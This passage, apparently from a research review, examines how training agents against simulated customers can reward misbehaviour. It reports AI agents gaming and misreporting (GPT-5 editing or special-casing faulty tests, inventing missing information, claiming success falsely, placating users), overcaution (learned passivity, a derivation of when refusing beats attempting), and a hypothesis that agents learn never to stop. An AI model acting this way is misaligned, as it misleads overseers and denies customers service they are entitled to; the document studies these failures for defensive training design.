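A more dishonest customer raises this threshold. If she rejected correct service every time, the state check would need a weight above 0.47.

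The simulated user in this example may accept an unwarranted refund even though it earns $1 - R$ and so has no reason to. With enough training it should learn to reject everything, which would leave the agent nothing to learn, but it can learn to reject refunds only if the agent offers them. If the developer optimises it against an agent that never gives unwarranted refunds, it learns to reject correct service but will probably still accept a refund, because it starts out as an agreeable language model. If the developer then freezes this simulated user and trains a new agent against it, the new agent can discover that the user accepts refunds.

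Mao and colleagues found that agents already give in to false complaints often enough for training to reinforce this, and Shi and colleagues found the same with false claims about approved disputes. Both groups tested agents without training them, so their results don't show how much more often an agent would give in after training with customers who reward giving in.

*RLVER* (2025) trained agents using a simulated user that talks to the agent about an emotional problem and scores its own emotional state, with that score as the agent's reward. Training raised the agent's result on an emotional support benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2. An agent rewarded this way might learn to understand people better, or to tell them whatever improves the score.

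*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested these trained agents with hostile users, who deny things they said earlier, escalate, or press for unconditional approval. The study ran 480 conversations with six types of adversarial user, and its scoring was designed to penalise formulaic replies. The best trained agent scored 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, and none of its conversations collapsed. It also detected users' hidden intentions 47% more often.

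The trained agent did not differ significantly from the untrained one on a separate measure of how well it tracked the user's emotional state, as opposed to improving it ($p = 0.650$). Placating would produce this pattern, because an agent can calm people down without following what they feel. An agent that follows their feelings but doesn't say so would produce it too. S K and colleagues draw no conclusion about what the model understands internally, and they limit the finding to this family of simulated users.

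These results don't show whether the agents placate users. The agents trained with RLVER's ordinary simulated users and met hostile ones only in the test. Their good scores are mildly reassuring about agents trained on a user's verdict, but they don't show what an agent would learn from a user who rejects good service on purpose. A more direct test would give the user a false complaint with a checkable answer, then compare how often the agent abandons a correct position before and after training.

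### Constant rejection

In the *SimRec* study, an agent searches a catalogue, inspects products, asks questions and makes recommendations. The simulated shopper normally responds to an unsuitable product by explaining what is wrong with it. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues replaced this shopper with one that rejects everything with the same sentence: "This recommendation does not meet my needs."

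With this sentence as the only feedback, the agent recommended a correct product in 168 of 901 test tasks (18.65%). An untrained agent did so in 176 (19.53%), and an agent trained by self-play, in which one model learned to play both the shopper and the recommender, did so in 186 (20.64%). The largest gap, 18 tasks, could easily be due to chance.

It isn't entirely clear whether the agent with the fixed sentence trained with it or only encountered it in the test. Its rate of malformed outputs and invalid tool calls was 11.90%, compared with 30.70% for the untrained agent, which suggests that it had some training. If so, training with a customer who only ever says no made the agent better at using its tools but not at finding the right product.

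The damage may have been small because the shopper had no influence on the score. A program compared each recommended product with a hidden list of correct ones, and a correct recommendation ended the conversation. The constant rejection was therefore accurate after a wrong recommendation, and lacked only an explanation. Such explanations added little in this benchmark. With a normal shopper, follow-up recommendations raised the fully trained agent's success rate from 20.64% to 24.08%.

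By contrast, Dai and colleagues trained a simulated restaurant owner whose agreement was itself the score, and the agent ended up worse than before training. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but both fit the earlier table of cheats by scoring method.

### Doing nothing

An agent can also learn that doing nothing is safest. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a program that returned empty responses and called no tools. It passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

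In some tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct database is then the unchanged one, so the program passed these tasks by never changing anything, without looking up a booking or reading a rule.

Nobody trained this program, so its result shows a gap in the scoring, not something an agent learned. The result is also for the original benchmark. Later versions have different tasks and checks, so a developer who uses one should run the do-nothing program on it before training, which takes little effort. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, gemini-3.8-flash also passed 38% of airline tasks with the standard customer. If their version of the tasks has the same gap, the do-nothing program would have matched that score.

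Training with invalid customers can teach the agent not to act. In normal training, when the correct answer is to change nothing, the update favours conversations in which the agent left the records alone, including any in which it barely responded, and when the correct answer is a change, it favours conversations in which the agent acted. But if a failure-seeking customer makes the second kind of task impossible, all eight conversations fail and the update no longer favours acting. Because the first kind of task still rewards inaction, the agent would do well on tasks that call for a refusal and become less likely to help with others.

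The studies here don't test this prediction directly. The developer could easily check it by training an agent on a mixture of these tasks, making some of the solvable ones impossible, and recording how often the agent files a change for an ordinary customer who is entitled to one.

### Invented solutions

An agent that can't complete a request can also pretend that it has, or guess the missing information. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle requests that they can't complete without talking to the user. Its 516 tasks are set in nine simulated apps for things like email, music and shopping. In some tasks the original request is infeasible, and in others it is ambiguous or needs the user's approval. A language model plays the user and has a short list of facts that it may reveal if the agent asks the right question.

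One user asks the agent to forward an announcement to an email address that doesn't exist. If the agent reports the problem, the user supplies the correct address. An agent that picks a likely contact from the address book has invented a solution.

The best agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each completed 61.8% of the infeasible tasks when they wrote code to operate the apps. When they called the tools one at a time, they completed only 25.5% and 28.4%. Chen and colleagues describe several common failures. Sometimes the agent doesn't notice that anything is wrong. In what they call "hallucinated self-resolution", it notices but makes up the missing information instead of asking.

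They also tested a user who refuses to reveal anything, the extreme case of the withheld-information cheat. GPT-5.5 completed 12.8% of tasks with this user, compared with 78.1% when it had all the user's information from the start. This confirms that the agent needs the user's help on most tasks. But 12.8% is also very close to the one-in-eight success rate in the first calculation.

All of these agents were tested, not trained. In training with the silent user, only successful conversations would receive positive reinforcement, and some of those successes would be guesses. For example, in one task the user wants to attach a workout note to an email and has two such notes, so an agent that chooses at random is right half the time. Asking a silent user which note to attach doesn't improve those odds, and it slightly lowers the agent's reward if the developer penalises long conversations. Eight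 rollouts of this task would teach the agent to attach a note without asking which one.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) provide more precise numbers for coding in *ImpossibleBench*. They changed the automatic tests for programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different answers to the same question, much as Davis might confirm the black chair and then insist that she had asked for grey. The instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Any solution that passed all the tests must have broken the instructions.

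GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and 54% of the conflicting ones. To pass, it edited the tests, wrote special cases for them, redefined when two values count as equal, or made a function track its calls and return a different answer each time. On shorter programming exercises, it cheated in only 2.9% of one-off tasks. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

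This study also tested the models without training them, but its cheating rates indicate how many examples of cheating a training update could reinforce. At a rate of 54%, almost every group of eight attempts would contain at least one cheat. Even at 2.9%, about a fifth of groups would, assuming the rate is the same for every task.

Two other results from *ImpossibleBench* apply to customer service. First, when agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks was 38%, compared with 33% for a single submission. A customer who keeps saying that the agent has failed gives it similar feedback. Second, agents cheated less when they could end the task by asking for human intervention. This option lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect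 on Claude Opus 4.1.

Some studies have trained models on tasks without a valid answer, though not with customers. Self-play experiments by Pu and colleagues and in *Explorer-Zero* suggest that such training could plausibly do harm, but their accuracy figures don't show whether the solver learned to guess, cheat or give up. Neither study gave the solver credit for reporting that a task couldn't be done.

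### Never giving up

The forum post *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* offers explanations, which its author calls speculative, for why recent models so often cheat on tasks or keep going by illegitimate means.

The argument starts with a training environment that has no simulated user. An agent that runs out of legitimate ideas could stop and say that it is stuck, but no one would read the message and the agent would get no reward. Only continuing can earn a reward, so after enough training the agent might learn never to stop. A more capable agent would also find smaller gaps in the scoring.

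Adding a simulated user may not fix this. Developers might reward the agent for reporting a missing file, which it discovers at once, but include no tasks in which the obstacle appears only after hours of work. The agent would then learn to report problems at the start of a task but not later on. Different companies build different environments, and their simulated users may disagree about when the agent should ask for clarification, propose something else or refuse. If the agent can't find a consistent rule, it may default to pursuing the task. The author writes that he has no direct evidence that simulated users are careless or inconsistent.

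The hypothesis applies to simulated users that try to make agents fail. Such a user might accept an honest "I can't do that" in one conversation and reject the same answer in the next, depending on what made earlier agents fail. This inconsistent feedback would keep the agent from learning when to stop.

Training could make the agent too passive or too persistent, depending on how tasks are scored. If the correct outcome is often an unchanged database, doing nothing often earns a reward, and the agent should become passive. If every task requires a visible result, doing nothing never earns a reward, and the agent should become too persistent. Training on both kinds of task could make the agent passive in one domain and too persistent in another.

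According to the post, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* collected solutions to Python problems from a model that was allowed to write special cases for faulty tests. The researchers removed every solution that did so, then trained a model on the rest without mentioning the permission. The trained model still cheated far more often than before. The reasoning in the honest solutions apparently leaned towards cheating. If the same holds for customer service, discarding every conversation in which the agent fooled the scorer might not be enough, because conversations with an impossible customer could teach bad habits even when the agent ends up behaving correctly.

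### Can unfair customers teach useful refusal?

The earlier objection to filtering out impossible requests also applies to training, since an agent needs practice at refusing them. But the agent can learn to refuse only if a good refusal scores higher than the alternatives. The table compares three ways to score Davis's demand for a desk, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| What the agent does | Database must show the black chair | Database must be unchanged | Unchanged, and the agent must explain the obstacle |
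|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the policy, declines and explains why | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends empty replies | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claims to have ordered the desk but does nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exchanges the chair without her consent | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first scoring rule applies when the simulated user improvises an impossible demand and nobody updates the correct answer. It rewards only the worst behaviour in the table. The second doesn't reward that behaviour, but it gives a good refusal the same score as silence or a lie. The third rewards only the agent that handled the request properly.

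AppWorld-UL uses a scoring rule of the third kind. For each infeasible task, its designers specified an alternative that the user will accept once the agent has explained the problem. Davis, for example, might settle for the black chair after hearing that the shop can't exchange a chair for a desk. The tests check that the agent achieved this alternative. For the stricter score (the 61.8% above), the agent must also have raised the problem with the user, so a lucky guess doesn't count. The designers ran a scripted solution for every task to confirm that an agent that asks the right questions can pass.

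Under this rule, demanding a desk no longer counts as cheating. In that sense, an invalid user's behaviour can teach the agent useful refusal only once the developer has made that behaviour valid.

An agent that earns rewards for refusing may refuse too often, though. Suppose it can't tell whether a request is possible, and puts the probability that it is impossible at $q$. If the request is possible, the agent would succeed with probability $p$. A correct refusal earns 1 and an unnecessary one earns 0. Refusing has the higher expected reward when $q > (1 - q)\,p$, or

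$$q > \frac{p}{1 + p}$$

For $p = 0.6$, the threshold is 0.375, so the agent does best to refuse some requests that are probably possible. The problem is worse with a difficult but fair customer. If $p$ is 0.2, the agent does best to refuse whenever the chance that the request is impossible exceeds 17%. A developer who trains the agent with very difficult customers and also rewards refusals would therefore teach it to turn them away.

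One solution is to deduct points for an unnecessary refusal. If the deduction is $c$, the threshold becomes

$$q > \frac{p + c}{1 + p + c}$$

With $c = 1$, it rises to 0.62 for $p = 0.6$ and to 0.55 for $p = 0.2$, so the agent should refuse only when the request is more likely than not to be impossible. The calculation ignores how a group-relative update rescales rewards, but it should get the direction right. The training set also needs possible requests that resemble impossible ones. If every customer who mentions a desk wants something forbidden, the agent can learn to refuse at the word "desk" without checking the policy.

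If the simulated user improvises an impossible demand, a judge has to recognise after the conversation that the original goal no longer applies and work out what the agent should have done. The detectors in the previous section often get this judgement wrong, and during training a mistake directly reinforces the wrong response. A judge that misses the demand will penalise a correct refusal, while one that mistakes a confused customer's request for an impossible demand will reward the agent for giving up.

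### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies trains matched agents against valid and invalid failure-seeking users. Such an experiment would train two copies of the same agent with the same tasks, scoring and amount of training. Both simulated users would earn rewards for the agent's failures, but only one would face an effective check on its validity.

Several studies include part of this comparison. Dai and colleagues compared agents trained with a collapsed and an unchanged simulated user, with the uncertainties already described. Pu and colleagues switched a validity filter on and off, but for programs instead of conversations. SENTINEL looks for the agent's weaknesses and writes new tasks around them. Each task is possible because the system carries out the correct tool calls before it writes the customer's request. The simulated customer is an ordinary language model that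 is not rewarded when the agent fails, and the study has no invalid tasks for comparison.

A result from SENTINEL also shows why the matched control matters. Wang and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate good conversations, which brought its success rate to 74.3%. From there, reinforcement learning on general tasks lowered the rate to 68.1%, while reinforcement learning on tasks aimed at the agent's weaknesses raised it to 78.1%. They suggest that the agent trained on general tasks may have fallen into loops of repeated tool calls or exploited flaws in the reward. Impossible requests probably don't explain the drop, because the general tasks also came from tool calls that had already worked. Without a matched control, a similar drop after training with a failure-seeking customer could be wrongly attributed to the customer.

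The final test would need customers that neither agent had met in training, preferably including real people. A success rate alone would not be enough, because an agent that had become passive and one that gave refunds to everybody could get the same score. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to separately count correct refusals, unnecessary refusals, changes the customer never approved, and false claims of success.
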